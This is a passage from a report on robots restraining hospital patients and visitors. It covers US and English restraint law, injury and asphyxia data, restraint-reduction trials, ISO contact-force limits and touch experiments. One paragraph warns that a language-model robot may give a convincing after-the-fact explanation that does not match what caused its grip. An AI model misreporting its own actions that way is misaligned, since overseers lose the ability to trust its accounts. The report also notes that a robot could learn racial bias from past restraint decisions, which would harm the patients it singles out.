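The guideline recommends that each hospital decide which techniques and equipment guards may use, and in which clinical and non-clinical situations. Guards should use the minimum force that achieves a lawful objective and stop once the person is under control. They should train every year and demonstrate physical competence. After each use of force, the hospital should give first aid to anyone hurt, document the incident and review it. Records from a robot's cameras and force sensors would usually be much better than those based on a guard's memory.

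William Marcisz, a security consultant Nicastro interviewed, thinks hospitals try to write down too many situations in advance. A 250-pound guard facing an agitated 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease has different considerations from a small guard facing an agitated man of 250 pounds. Marcisz would let guards decide, as long as they can explain afterwards why they acted.

This approach is sensible for people but risky for robots that run on language models, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation afterward whether or not it describes what caused the grip. A hospital that wants to rely on a robot's reasons should record what the software computed before the robot moved, and treat any later explanation from the robot as weak evidence.

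Hospital policies on force against patients tend to follow the federal rule closely. A policy from the hospital group Trinity Health (2024) bars staff from restraining patients with handcuffs, shackles, spit masks or hoods. A police officer who applies such a device must stay and supervise the prisoner directly. UPMC, a large hospital group based in Pittsburgh, files its *Restraint and Seclusion* policy (2024) under nursing rather than security. The policy has separate procedures for violent or self-destructive patients, which cover the order, the first assessment, the care plan, further assessments and ending the restraint.

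Some hospital systems have their own police, who follow different rules from nurses about what they may do to the same patient. The California Department of State Hospitals' *Handcuffing and Restraints* (2026) covers detentions and arrests and is subject to a separate policy on force. A robot in such a hospital could work for the nurses or the police, so the hospital would have to decide which before switching it on.

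### English rules on patients and disruptive visitors

In England, the Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018 regulates force against mental health inpatients in NHS hospitals and in private hospitals that treat NHS patients. Campaigners call it Seni's Law after Olaseni Lewis, who died in 2010 after police officers restrained him in a London psychiatric hospital. The Act adds duties to have a policy on force, tell patients about it, train staff, keep records and publish statistics, but it does not authorise force. Staff need a separate legal basis for that, such as the Mental Health Act or the Mental Capacity Act.

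Unlike the American rule, the Act distinguishes between kinds of restraint. Physical restraint is physical contact intended to prevent, restrict or subdue movement of any part of the patient's body. Mechanical restraint is the use of a device that is intended to do the same and is "for the primary purpose of behavioural control". A belt that ties a patient to a bed is clearly mechanical restraint. A care robot is a device, but its primary purpose is to lift people and fetch things.

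The better reading is that the type of restraint depends on the purpose of the particular use. When the robot grips a patient to stop them from hitting someone, it is being used to control behaviour, so the hold is mechanical restraint. If a court looked at the purpose of the whole machine instead, the hold would probably count as physical restraint, because it involves physical contact. A hospital would have to record the hold either way, unless the force was negligible. But it might record it in the wrong category, and a rise in mechanical restraint could then go unnoticed.

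Both definitions also require an intention to restrict movement, which raises the same difficulty as battery. If no human intended the hold, a hospital could argue that it never used force as the Act defines it. That would defeat the purpose of keeping records. Parliament could prevent this by extending the definitions to cover contact that has the effect of restricting movement.

The record must include the reason for the force, its type and duration, any efforts to avoid it, and the name and job title of each staff member who used it. If an autonomous robot held the person, there may be no name to enter. Police officers who come to help staff in a mental health unit must wear and operate a body camera where reasonably practicable. A robot could easily meet a similar requirement, since it needs cameras to find its way around.

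The Act covers only mental health units, but hospitals may adopt wider policies. Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Trust's *Prevention and Safe Management of Risk Incidents* (2025) also applies to staff in the trust's community hospitals for physical health.

NHS hospitals have a power over visitors that the federal rule does not give American hospitals. Section 119 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offence to cause a nuisance or disturbance to NHS staff on hospital premises and then refuse to leave, in both cases without a reasonable excuse. The maximum fine is £1,000. People who are there for their own medical advice, treatment or care are exempt, unless they have already received it or the hospital has refused it to them within the past eight hours.

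Under section 120, an authorised officer who reasonably suspects this offence may remove the person, or authorise another member of NHS staff to do so, with reasonable force if necessary. An authorised officer is a staff member the NHS body has given this power. The officer may not order a removal if there is reason to believe the person needs medical care, or that removal would endanger their physical or mental health. Section 121 allows the government to publish guidance on matters such as training, the degree of force and record-keeping.

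The offence requires that the person refused to leave when a police officer or a member of NHS staff asked them to. A robot is neither, so if it asks a shouting visitor to go and the visitor refuses, the offence may not be complete, in which case nobody can yet use the power of removal. A nurse who speaks through the robot's loudspeaker is making the request herself, which should be enough.

The power also has limits. A visitor who sits quietly by a bed after visiting hours is breaking the hospital's rule but may not be disturbing any staff. And because the Act concerns NHS hospital premises, the care home in Case C has to rely on the ordinary law of trespass.

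*Reducing risk in physical intervention*, British guidance for security staff, treats physical intervention as a last resort and warns against holds that can damage the neck or spine, affect breathing or restrict blood flow. Guards who use excessive force can lose their licence and job and be prosecuted. These penalties don't deter a robot, so the hospital has to build the limits into the machine and test them.

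### Which conditions a robot could meet

The table shows how well an autonomous robot would meet each condition. "Needs a human" means that the condition's wording requires a person or that only a person could reasonably meet it.

| Condition | Autonomous robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **US hospital patients** | | |
| Immediate physical safety at stake | Unclear | Depends on how well its model distinguishes danger from disobedience |
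| Less restrictive steps considered first | Could meet | It can speak, call staff and log each attempt |
| Order from a responsible practitioner | Needs a human | A robot holds no clinical licence |
| Release at the earliest possible time | Unclear | It can let go at once, but must recognise that the danger has passed |
| Face-to-face assessment within an hour | Needs a human | CMS requires a qualified person at the bedside |
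| Monitoring during restraint | Needs a human | Its sensors can assist a practitioner or trained staff member |
| Restraint by trained staff | Unclear | Depends on whether staff used the robot or it acted alone |
| Record of the incident | Could meet in part | It can log times and forces, but staff must record the clinical reasons |
| **English mental health inpatients** | | |
| Name of the staff member who used force | Unclear | There may be no such person |
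| **Visitors to NHS hospitals** | | |
| Request to leave by staff or police | Needs a human | Staff can speak through the robot |
| Suspicion of an offence and check for medical need | Needs a human | The Act gives the decision to an authorised officer |
| Physical removal by authorised staff | Unclear | Staff might use a robot as a tool, but can't authorise it as a colleague |

The American ban on standing orders is a serious obstacle to programming a robot in advance. Suppose a doctor sets a robot to hold a patient's hands whenever he reaches for his breathing tube. This is an order to restrain him as needed, which the rule forbids. CMS's guidance makes an exception for repetitive self-mutilation, but that would not cover a patient who is confused and uncomfortable.

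A general setting that has the robot catch the arm of any patient who attacks someone looks more like an emergency policy, which hospitals may have. But such policies cover when trained people may act, and the rule gives patients a right to "safe implementation of restraint or seclusion by trained staff". If the robot starts a hold by itself, no trained person has implemented it, so on a plain reading even a well-judged hold breaks this part of the rule. CMS might overlook a three-second grip that prevented a broken jaw, but a hospital shouldn't count on that.

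Most of these problems disappear if a trained nurse in the room tells the robot to hold the patient's arm. The robot is then equipment that she uses. She can judge the danger, watch the patient's breathing, call for the order and end the hold. The federal rule therefore favours holds that a person chose and supervises, the opposite of H.5444. The federal approach is better because the nurse can notice a mistake in time to correct it.

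A remote operator could meet some of these requirements but not others. The hospital could train the operator, and it would keep that duty even if it hired one from the robot's manufacturer, because CMS makes hospitals responsible for contracted services. The operator can recognise that a patient is frightened and open the robot's hand. But they can't carry out the one-hour assessment, and if the patient is also in seclusion, they can't do the monitoring from another city.

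Remote operation raises a similar question about one-to-one observation, in which a staff member watches a single high-risk patient at all times. CMS wants that person to be able to intervene immediately. An ordinary video link doesn't allow this, but a robot with usable arms at the bedside might, if CMS accepted an operator's intervention through a machine.

None of this would let a hospital run a ward with fewer clinicians. Wisconsin's health department tells hospitals that security staff are "not a substitute for qualified patient care staff", and the argument is at least as strong for robots. A hospital could leave a robot on an understaffed ward at night to watch, talk to patients and call for help. But if the robot holds a violent patient, a practitioner has to give an order within minutes, and someone qualified has to be at the bedside within an hour.

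## Injury records and trials from restraint by hospital staff

The hospital rules are strict because restraint can injure or kill even when trained people do it. Nobody has comparable records for robots, so the records of restraint by people are the closest evidence of what a robot's hold might do to someone.

### How often restraint hurts patients and staff

*Physical Harm and Death in the Context of Coercive Measures* (Kersting, Hirsch and Steinert, 2019) reviewed 67 studies, most of them reports of one or a few cases. The largest study of holding by hand used figures from 40 British mental health trusts for 2013 to 2017, and the injury rate was about 1% for patients and 3% for staff. In an older study of 680 restraints in a single trust, the rates were 4% for patients and 17% for staff.

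*Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment*, a review of restraint in emergency care outside hospitals, found estimates of minor harm ranging from under 2% to 31% of restrained patients. Differences in record-keeping could explain much of this gap, since one team may write down a bruise that another ignores.

It also matters whether a study counts holds or people. In a brain-injury unit in Kersting and colleagues' review, staff held 75 patients 1,427 times in a year, an average of 19 times each. Eleven of the patients (14.7%) were injured that year. There were 14 injuries in total, so the risk per hold was again about 1%. A resident with dementia whom a robot steers away from the stairs several times a week would accumulate risk in the same way, even if each hold were fairly safe.

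In both British studies that report staff injuries, restraint hurt staff more often than patients. This is a point in favour of robots, since a robot that catches a patient's fist spares a nurse from doing it.

Straps carry other risks. *Investigating the association of mechanical restraint with somatic harmful outcomes* (Baandrup and Kruse, 2024) followed 13,022 Danish psychiatric patients whom staff had belted to a bed at least once. It compared the 30 days after each restraint with the rest of the same person's time in the study. Patients were 5.5 times as likely to die in those 30 days. There was one extra death for about every 4,000 restraints and one extra injury for about every 3,200.

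Comparing people with themselves rules out lasting differences between them, such as sex, as an explanation. However, staff use belts when patients are most disturbed, and that state may itself be dangerous. Deaths, injuries and cardiac arrests were more common with longer restraint. This suggests that the belts caused some of the harm, though the sickest patients may also have been restrained longest.

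It is doubtful that restraint prevents falls, which is its purpose in Case D, where a resident with dementia heads for a stairwell. In one hospital study that Kersting and colleagues cite, staff had restrained 25% of the patients who fell and 8% of those who did not. Staff presumably restrain unsteady patients more, so this doesn't prove that restraint causes falls, but their review found no good evidence that it prevents them. Because these studies concern belts, vests and similar devices, they are evidence against letting a robot keep a resident in a chair all afternoon, but not against letting it catch somebody on the top step.

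The review also includes a survey of 122 deaths in mechanical restraints. Three of these patients set fire to the restraint to escape, and a fourth burned to death when a cigarette ignited oxygen. In Case A, a visitor lights a cigarette beside an oxygen supply. The robot should therefore take the cigarette but not keep hold of the visitor, who may need to run.

### How a face-down hold can kill

The usual example of positional asphyxia, in which posture prevents breathing, is a face-down hold on the floor. Tyr, Lindeman and colleagues (2025), in *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden*, found 52 sudden deaths during restraint between 1992 and 2024. In 47 of them the person was mainly face down. They propose that the person first reaches a state of extreme exertion, and that the hold then tips them into cardiac arrest. In more detail, this happens as follows:

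1. **The struggle.** An agitated person fights with all their strength, and their muscles produce lactic acid and carbon dioxide. To get rid of the carbon dioxide, they may need to breathe 80 to 100 litres of air a minute, compared with 4 to 6 at rest.
2. **The hold.** Staff turn the person face down, often with weight on the back. The chest and abdomen can't expand fully, and the large vein that returns blood to the heart narrows.
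3. **The misreading.** Carbon dioxide builds up and the person feels desperate for air. They push up, twist and perhaps shout that they can't breathe. Staff can easily take this for resistance and press harder, which makes breathing harder still.
4. **The collapse.** The blood becomes more acidic, oxygen runs short and the heart stops, sometimes moments after the person was talking.

Blood samples support this account. In 15 of the Swedish cases, hospitals measured the blood's acidity while trying to revive the person. The average pH was 6.52 (normal is 7.35 to 7.45), far more acidic than in patients whose hearts had stopped for other reasons. Tyr and colleagues accept that this does not prove their model.

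In the Swedish model, the face-down position becomes deadly only after extreme exertion. Some researchers have concluded that the position is harmless, because healthy volunteers tolerate it in laboratories. Tyr and colleagues reply that the volunteers had done only moderate exercise, such as four minutes of cycling, and that nobody could ethically exhaust volunteers completely and then hold them down. A Canadian study of 3,564 police restraints found no deaths in the face-down position. Both the laboratory results and the Canadian study are compatible with the Swedish model.

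Police restrained most of the 52 people who died in the Swedish cases, and 69% of the dead had taken stimulants. But nursing staff acting alone restrained four of the 52, all face down, and none of those four had alcohol or stimulants in their blood. In two of the four cases, no pressure on the body is recorded, so a rule against leaning on someone's back would not be enough to make a face-down hold safe. The IAHSS Foundation warns that even pressure on the arms and legs can stop a person lying face down from moving their chest or abdomen enough to breathe adequately.

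It also describes a death at the Rosebud Indian Health Service hospital in South Dakota in 2018. A 35-year-old man who had taken methamphetamine was hallucinating and refused medicine to calm him. A security officer handcuffed him face down on the floor while other employees helped hold him. When he kept resisting, they pepper-sprayed him. He died of an apparent heart attack, although the hospital had not released the specific cause.

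### How often hospital security uses force

Hospital staff call security guards much more often than the guards use force. *Hospital Security Team Involvement in Emergency Mental Health Care of Patients* (Southerland, Beck and colleagues, 2025) examined two years of security logs from an emergency department in Ohio. Guards answered 9,288 calls about patients, almost 13 a day. In 59% of them, the guards only stood by. In another 29%, the patient was not following directions or was confused. Guards helped restrain patients 537 times, about once for every 260 visits to the department. Most of these patients were aggressive, but in 107 cases the reason was medical, such as a risk of falling or pulling out tubes.

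*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Patient Restraint in Emergency Departments* gives a similar rate for 13 American hospitals. Doctors ordered restraint for violent behaviour in 0.5% of 4.26 million visits. The rate was 9% among patients the police brought in.

In the same data, staff restrained Black patients in 0.59% of visits and white patients in 0.46%. Johnson, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Disparate Application of Physical Restraints*, studied 6,631 mental health emergencies at two San Francisco hospitals, where staff restrained 19% of Black patients and 14% of white patients. After adjusting for factors such as age, housing, insurance and how patients arrived, they found that Black patients' odds of restraint were 1.54 times those of Asian patients, the group with the lowest rate. White patients' odds were 1.20 times those of Asian patients, a difference that could be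 due to chance. Patients who already had a mental health diagnosis on file had lower odds of restraint than patients without one, perhaps because staff knew more about them.

None of these studies measured how dangerously each patient behaved, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to prejudice. Prejudice is plausibly part of it, since several hospital employees interviewed for *Healthcare Staff Perspectives and Experiences of Racism's Impact on Care* said they were afraid of Black patients and saw them as a threat. *Physical restraint use in a United States intensive care unit* found no gap, with staff restraining 39% of Black patients and 39% of white patients.

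### Why the figures say little about visitors

The injury studies cover patients and people in police custody, and the Ohio log categories describe patients. Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital counts every use of force by sheriff's deputies on its campus, which should include force against visitors. The City of San Francisco's *EOC Annual Security Report* (2023) lists 56 incidents in the year to mid-2023, and the person subjected to force was Black in 23 of them. Deputies were helping to restrain patients in 17 of the 56. The report doesn't divide the other 39 into patients and visitors.

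Other sources separate patients from visitors, but they measure violence or security warnings rather than restraint. In a survey covered by Security Magazine, patients committed 75% of hospital violence and visitors 9%. If guards used force in the same proportions, they would use it on about eight patients for every visitor, but nobody has checked whether they do. *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* found security warnings on the records of babies under one year old, which were presumably about the parents. Black children's records carried such warnings more often.

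Individual cases show that hospital staff do use force against visitors. *Expect Excessive Force Allegations if Security Harms ED Patient* (2017) describes relatives who slipped through a locked door to take home a patient whom the hospital was holding after a suicide attempt. Security told them to leave, and a fight followed. One relative sued, but filed too late for a court to decide whether the force was reasonable. There is no injury rate for the visitors in cases A to C. A healthy visitor would probably withstand a hold better than a sick patient, but might also fight harder.

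### Programmes that reduced restraint

The best evidence on reducing restraint comes from Safewards, a set of ten changes to how nurses deal with patients on psychiatric wards. For example, nurses say something good about each patient at shift handover, look out for bad news a patient may be about to receive, and keep a box of calming objects such as stress toys and textured blankets.

*Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of Safewards on 31 wards at 15 hospitals in and around London. The researchers randomly assigned 16 wards to Safewards and 15 to a programme to improve the staff's own health, with pedometers and healthy snacks. They told both groups to expect calmer wards, so that a difference in expectations would not favour Safewards. After every shift, the nurse in charge recorded "conflict", such as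 aggression or attempts to abscond, and "containment", such as restraint, seclusion, forced medication or special observation.

On shifts with at least one such event, Safewards reduced conflict by 15% and containment by 23.2% compared with the other programme. Bowers and colleagues first published the containment figure as 26.4% and corrected it in 2016. The proportion of shifts with no events did not change significantly.

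The trial's main weakness is that nurses returned fewer than half of the forms in the final phase. Bowers and colleagues calculated that the benefit for containment would vanish if the additional missing shifts on Safewards wards had averaged one more containment event each. That is a large difference, since 42% of shifts on those wards had no containment to begin with, but nurses may well skip the paperwork on their worst shifts. The trial also doesn't show how far physical holds fell, only how far containment fell overall. *Safewards*, a later study of wards adopting the programme, cites evidence that serious measures such as restraint tend to rise and fall with total containment. It also lists further trials and evaluations by Baumgardt, Fletcher and their colleagues.

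American programmes report much larger reductions. The Patient Safety Movement Foundation's *Restraint Safety Actionable Patient Safety Solutions* (2022) reports that a Massachusetts initiative for children and adolescents cut restraint and seclusion by 89%. It also reports that Florida State Hospital cut restraint by 54% and saved nearly $2.9 million, partly through fewer injuries to staff and patients.

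These figures compare a hospital or a state with its own past, which is weaker evidence than a trial. Managers often start a programme after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The patients, the staff or the way people record restraint may change at the same time. Staff may also replace one kind of restraint with another that nobody is counting. A control group on similar wards would go through most of the same changes, so researchers can subtract their effect. Bowers and colleagues found 103 evaluations that relied on official statistics before and after a change, but only 20 studies with any control group and five randomised trials.

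*Trauma-Informed Care on mental health wards*, for instance, reports that restraints fell by 20%, from 16.1 a month in the year before a new approach was introduced to 12.9 a month in the four years after. This is close to the Safewards result, but the later period included the pandemic, and there was no control group to show what would have happened without the new approach. Price's *Health Commission Security Staffing Update Memo* (2023) reports that use of force by deputies at San Francisco General fell from 111 incidents in 2019–20 to 56 in 2022–23. A team trained in calming people took over many calls during those years, but they also included the pandemic.

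Still, if the Massachusetts figure is roughly right, most of the earlier restraints of children there were avoidable. A robot that held patients as often as staff do now would repeat many unnecessary holds, even if it held them gently.

### What this implies for robots

A robot does not get tired, panic or take revenge, but the records don't show how many injuries happened because a nurse was exhausted or angry, so we don't know whether this is a large advantage. *Mechanical restraint in inpatient psychiatric settings* summarises the nearest evidence, a Danish study of 259 admissions that found no link between restraint and staffing levels, the carers' experience or changes of shift. The study covers how often staff restrain people, not how roughly, so it doesn't show whether exhausted or angry staff cause more injuries.

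A robot could also be prejudiced. If a company trained it on past decisions about whom to restrain, it could learn the racial gap in those decisions.

The deaths are much more relevant to whether a robot would notice distress. Trained people have mistaken suffocation for defiance even though they could see the person's face and hear them speak. A robot that measures only how hard someone pushes has less information. If its software tightens the grip whenever the person struggles, it will repeat the third step of positional asphyxia. If it treats a limp body as a sign of cooperation, it may keep holding someone whose heart has stopped. Fixed rules can prevent part of this problem, such as never holding anyone face down, never pressing on the trunk, and letting go and calling for help when a person says they can't breathe or suddenly stops moving. Some people would lie to get free, but that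 is a much smaller harm than a death.

There is less evidence on whether hospitals would use force more often if a robot were always nearby. The same review describes a Japanese study of 7,074 admissions in which restraint and seclusion were more likely on wards with more nurses. Perhaps staff use force more often when more of them are available, or perhaps hospitals put more nurses where patients are more disturbed. The Ohio logs include thousands of calls in which a patient was merely uncooperative or confused. In such cases, it would be tempting to let a robot already beside the bed take hold of the patient before anyone had tried talking to them. A hospital group could measure whether robots increase the use of force by introducing them on randomly chosen wards first and counting every hold, by robots and by staff, on all its wards.

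## Measured limits on how hard a robot may press or hold

Engineers have set numerical limits on how hard a robot may press on a person, mainly for factories. A contact-force limit is the greatest force or pressure a safety standard lets a robot apply to a given part of the body. The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that work beside factory workers. ISO copied them unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, its revised standard for industrial robot installations, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

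### How researchers set the limits

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small block against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, explains that each limit is the third quartile of the results. Three quarters of the volunteers therefore began to feel pain at or below the limit.

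The force limits have weaker support. They come from a survey of 180 publications, and DGUV describes them as lying below the threshold of even minor injury. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call them preliminary because nobody had verified them on people. The researchers tested 112 volunteers to get better limits, but ISO kept the old ones in 2025. In the study's pinching tests, the volunteer held a switch while an experimenter cranked a rod against their body at a millimetre a second. When it began to hurt, the volunteer pressed the switch further and the rod sprang back. In the impact tests, a weighted pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. The study's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage nerves.

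The table gives DGUV's force limits for the parts of the body a care robot is most likely to touch. Ten newtons (N) is roughly the weight of one kilogram. Steady contact means the person is trapped and can't move away. A brief impact lasts less than half a second.

| Part of the body | Steady contact (N) | Brief impact (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 |
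| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 300 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 |
| Face | 65 | No separate limit |

Contact within these forces may still hurt. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 to 107 N, depending on the part of the body. Results differ a lot between studies because researchers press with different surfaces, and a broad soft pad hurts less than a narrow edge at the same force.

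### How fast a robot may bump into someone

A force limit implies a speed limit. The standard's model treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot runs into the person, the flesh compresses like a spring, and the force peaks when both are moving at the same speed. The energy that has gone into the spring by then must not exceed what it stores at the force limit:

½ μ v² = F² / (2k)

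Solving for v gives the greatest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here v is the robot's speed relative to the person just before contact, F is the force limit, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The effective masses m_H and m_R are the parts of the person's and the robot's mass that take part in the collision. The reduced mass μ combines the two and is always smaller than either.

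Suppose Unitree's 70 kg H2 walks into someone's chest. F is 280 N and k is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the standard's effective mass for the chest, 40 kg. The reduced mass is then about 25.5 kg, and v is 0.35 m/s, roughly a quarter of walking pace. At that speed the chest would compress by about 11 mm.

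ISO's simplified formula uses half of the robot's moving mass plus its load, which raises the speed limit to 0.41 m/s. That may be reasonable for an arm bolted to a workbench, but all of a walking humanoid moves forward, so the full mass is the safer assumption. The limit is much lower for a person with their back to a wall, who can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the person's effective mass, m_H, as infinite in such cases and using the 140 N limit for steady force, which gives 0.11 m/s.

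In Case B, where a visitor is about to strike a resident, a robot moving at 0.35 m/s would need almost six seconds to cross two metres. It could go faster over empty floor and brake before touching anyone, but it would probably still arrive after the blow.

A robot can more easily stay within the limits when catching the visitor's arm, because its hand is much lighter than its whole body. If the hand has an effective mass of 5 kg, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 1.3 m/s against a forearm. But v is a relative speed, and a punch can travel at several metres per second, so the robot could exceed the limit even if it held its arm still in the punch's path.

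### Holding someone who pulls away

When a person pulls against a hand that doesn't move, the hand presses on them as hard as they pull. To keep the force below 160 N, a robot holding a wrist therefore has to give way when the person pulls harder than that, however gently it grips.

Adults can pull harder than that, at least when standing. *Development of a single resistance to damage metric for mosquito nets*, which considers how hard people tug on fabric, gives 75 N for a seated person pulling down steadily with one arm, and predicts that a sudden jerk would exert more. A standing person can also use their legs and weight. As a rough estimate, a 70 kg person whose shoes grip the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 can pull with about 340 N before slipping, which is more than twice the steady limit for the wrist or the chest.

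So a robot that respects the limits can hold a seated person who tugs with one arm, but not a healthy visitor who leans back and pulls hard. It could reliably restrain only people too weak to pull as hard as the limit, and researchers did not derive the limits from measurements of such people.

Current humanoids could not hold a fit adult for long. NEO's arm payload corresponds to about 80 N, and the H2 Plus's peak payload to about 150 N. Payload is only a rough guide to how hard an arm can resist a pull, which also depends on the arm's posture.

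How hard a robot must squeeze to hold a wrist also depends on its grip. If it pinches the wrist between two pads with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each pad has to press as hard as the person pulls, whether that is 75 N or 340 N. Fingers that close into a ring hardly need to squeeze, because a hand is usually wider than the wrist behind it. But when the person pulls, the ring concentrates the force on a narrow strip of skin and bone.

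The limits also miss some of the ways a hold can injure, because they cover force and pressure on the surface of the body but not twisting. A sideways force of 160 N on the wrist of an outstretched arm, 60 cm from the shoulder, puts a torque of nearly 100 newton-metres on the shoulder. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) names excessive force on muscles and joints as one of the main hazards of robots that move patients' limbs, and says that the field still needs acceptable limits for joints.

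The limits also don't allow for the extra air a person needs after a struggle. The volunteers were relaxed and could stop the test as soon as it hurt, so a steady 140 N on the chest could be dangerous for someone who has been fighting a robot, even if it isn't painful.

### Why the limits do not suit frail people

Bessler and colleagues warn that the limits are based on data from healthy adults and do not suit children, elderly people or patients. Behrens and colleagues' newer results also apply to people of working age.

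Using pain as the limit assumes, as Zanella and colleagues acknowledge, that pressure too light to hurt is also too light to injure. This is plausible for a healthy worker but less so for a resident with brittle bones or skin that tears easily. Illness can also dull pain as well as sharpen it, and a resident with advanced dementia may feel pain but be unable to report it.

The collision formula also gives the wrong result for light people. If the effective mass of the chest is 25 kg instead of 40, the permitted speed rises from 0.35 to 0.41 m/s, because a lighter person is pushed away more easily and their chest compresses less. But for a frail resident, being pushed away is the main danger, because they may fall and break a hip. DGUV says that a robot must not knock a worker over, but the formula has no term for falls.

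A care home could measure how much force its own residents tolerate, but that would mean pressing on people with dementia until it hurts, which would be hard to justify. The home would do better to set the robot's limits far below the factory ones. The robot would then let go of nearly everyone who pulls, which is usually the right result.

### When a balancing robot falls

Stopping an industrial robot arm and locking its brakes usually makes it safe. A humanoid on two legs has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company helping to write the new standard for such machines, presents this as the central difficulty.

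A robot is more likely to fall when it is holding a person. If a 70 kg robot's feet extend 12 cm in front of its centre of mass, a steady forward pull of about 70 N at a height of 1.2 m will tip it over unless it leans back or takes a step. That is slightly less than the figure for a seated person pulling with one arm. A well-controlled robot will step, but in a narrow room it may step onto the person's foot or trip over a walking frame.

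A robot that toppled onto a resident would exceed the contact limits many times over. The chest limit in the worked example allows about 1.6 joules to go into the person's body. If the robot's centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor, toppling releases about 600 joules. The floor would absorb much of this, but even a small fraction would exceed the limit if it went into the resident's body.

The designer also has to decide what the hand does when the power fails. If the robot falls with its hand closed, it drags the person down, but if the hand opens, a resident who was leaning on the robot loses their support. Opening is the better default for a hold that the person is resisting, while a robot that is carrying someone needs enough reserve power to put them down. A wide, heavy base on wheels avoids most of the problem because it stays upright without power, so a home that wants a robot to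 steady or catch people has good reason to choose one with wheels instead of legs.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies. It found that most dealt with physical safety, including how robots cope with faults and falls, but that safety standards lagged behind the technology. There seem to be no published measurements of the forces involved when a humanoid falls on a person it is holding.

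### Which standards apply to a care robot

ISO 10218-2:2025 contains the limits on how hard a robot may press or hold a person, but it does not apply to care robots. It excludes health care, law enforcement, household products, service robots, and lifting or transporting people (ISO, 2025). It also does not cover hazards that arise when the public has access, so it would not protect a hospital visitor.

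The closest standard is ISO 13482, which has covered personal care robots since 2014. ISO (2024) circulated a draft revision that extends to service robots in general, with clauses on collisions, physical contact and autonomous decisions. The draft excludes medical devices and robots for "military or public force application", and sets no requirements for transporting people. According to the draft, data in some of the older standards it relies on may not fit elderly people and children. In June 2026, ISO listed the final draft as awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may be out.

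Standards for robots that balance are less advanced. The draft of ISO 25785-1 was still under committee review in June 2026. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a care home.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from January 2027. Under the directive, a manufacturer that follows the official European version of a standard can presume that its machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. The draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that matches its clauses to the new regulation, so following it could give manufacturers the same presumption under the regulation. The regulation does not apply in England or the United States, but a company that sells in all three markets may well build one machine to satisfy it.

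Judging by their scopes and definitions, none of these standards has a category for contact against a person's will. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* divides contact between people and robots into desired contact and collisions. A robot's grip on a struggling visitor fits neither category, since the visitor doesn't want the contact and the contact isn't accidental. The draft of ISO 13482 defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, which could include a hold that the person being held has refused.

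In the factory rules, the closest case to a robot holding someone is a worker whose arm is trapped. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. A care robot with such a switch within the person's reach could steady or briefly stop them, but it could not restrain anyone able to use the switch.

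## Experiments in which robots touch people or block their way

A touch can stay far below every force limit and still upset someone. Several research groups have recorded how people react when a robot touches them unasked or pushes past them.

### The same touch with two explanations

At Georgia Tech in Atlanta, a robot called Cody wiped the forearms of 56 students, mostly of engineering, in a mock hospital room. Chen, King and colleagues first described the experiment in *Touched by a robot* (2011) and gave a fuller account in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (2013). Cody had two arms on a wheeled base, no head, and a flat plastic hand wrapped in a piece of towel. Each participant lay in a hospital bed while Cody reached over, moved its hand along the forearm and back, and withdrew. The force averaged 2.4 N, about the weight of a 250 g pack of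 butter.

The robot Cody touched all the students with the same movement, but told half of them that it was cleaning them and told the others, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." In the comfort group, 10 of 28 students said they would have preferred no touch, compared with 1 of 28 in the cleaning group. Students also rated the cleaning touch as more necessary, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the comforting touch.

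So people judge a robot's touch partly by what they think it is for. This is encouraging where a robot can truthfully say it is stopping a fall. But the students' arms were presumably clean already, so a plausible explanation was enough. A robot that says "let me help you back to your chair" may meet less resistance than one that says "you can't go out", even if both hold the resident in the same way. A care home that chose the first sentence for this reason would be misleading people to get their cooperation.

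Chen and colleagues also tested warnings by having Cody speak to half of the students before the touch and to the rest afterwards. Warned students felt more agitated and were more likely to wish that the robot had not touched them, although the researchers had expected the warning to help. Cody had been silent for minutes, and three of the warned students said its voice startled them. The unwarned students could watch the arm approach for about seven seconds, which probably served as a warning. Even so, 11 of them said they would have liked a spoken one.

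Both explanations presented the touch as benefiting the student, whereas a robot that stops a visitor to enforce a rule is acting for someone else.

### Robots that nudge people out of their way

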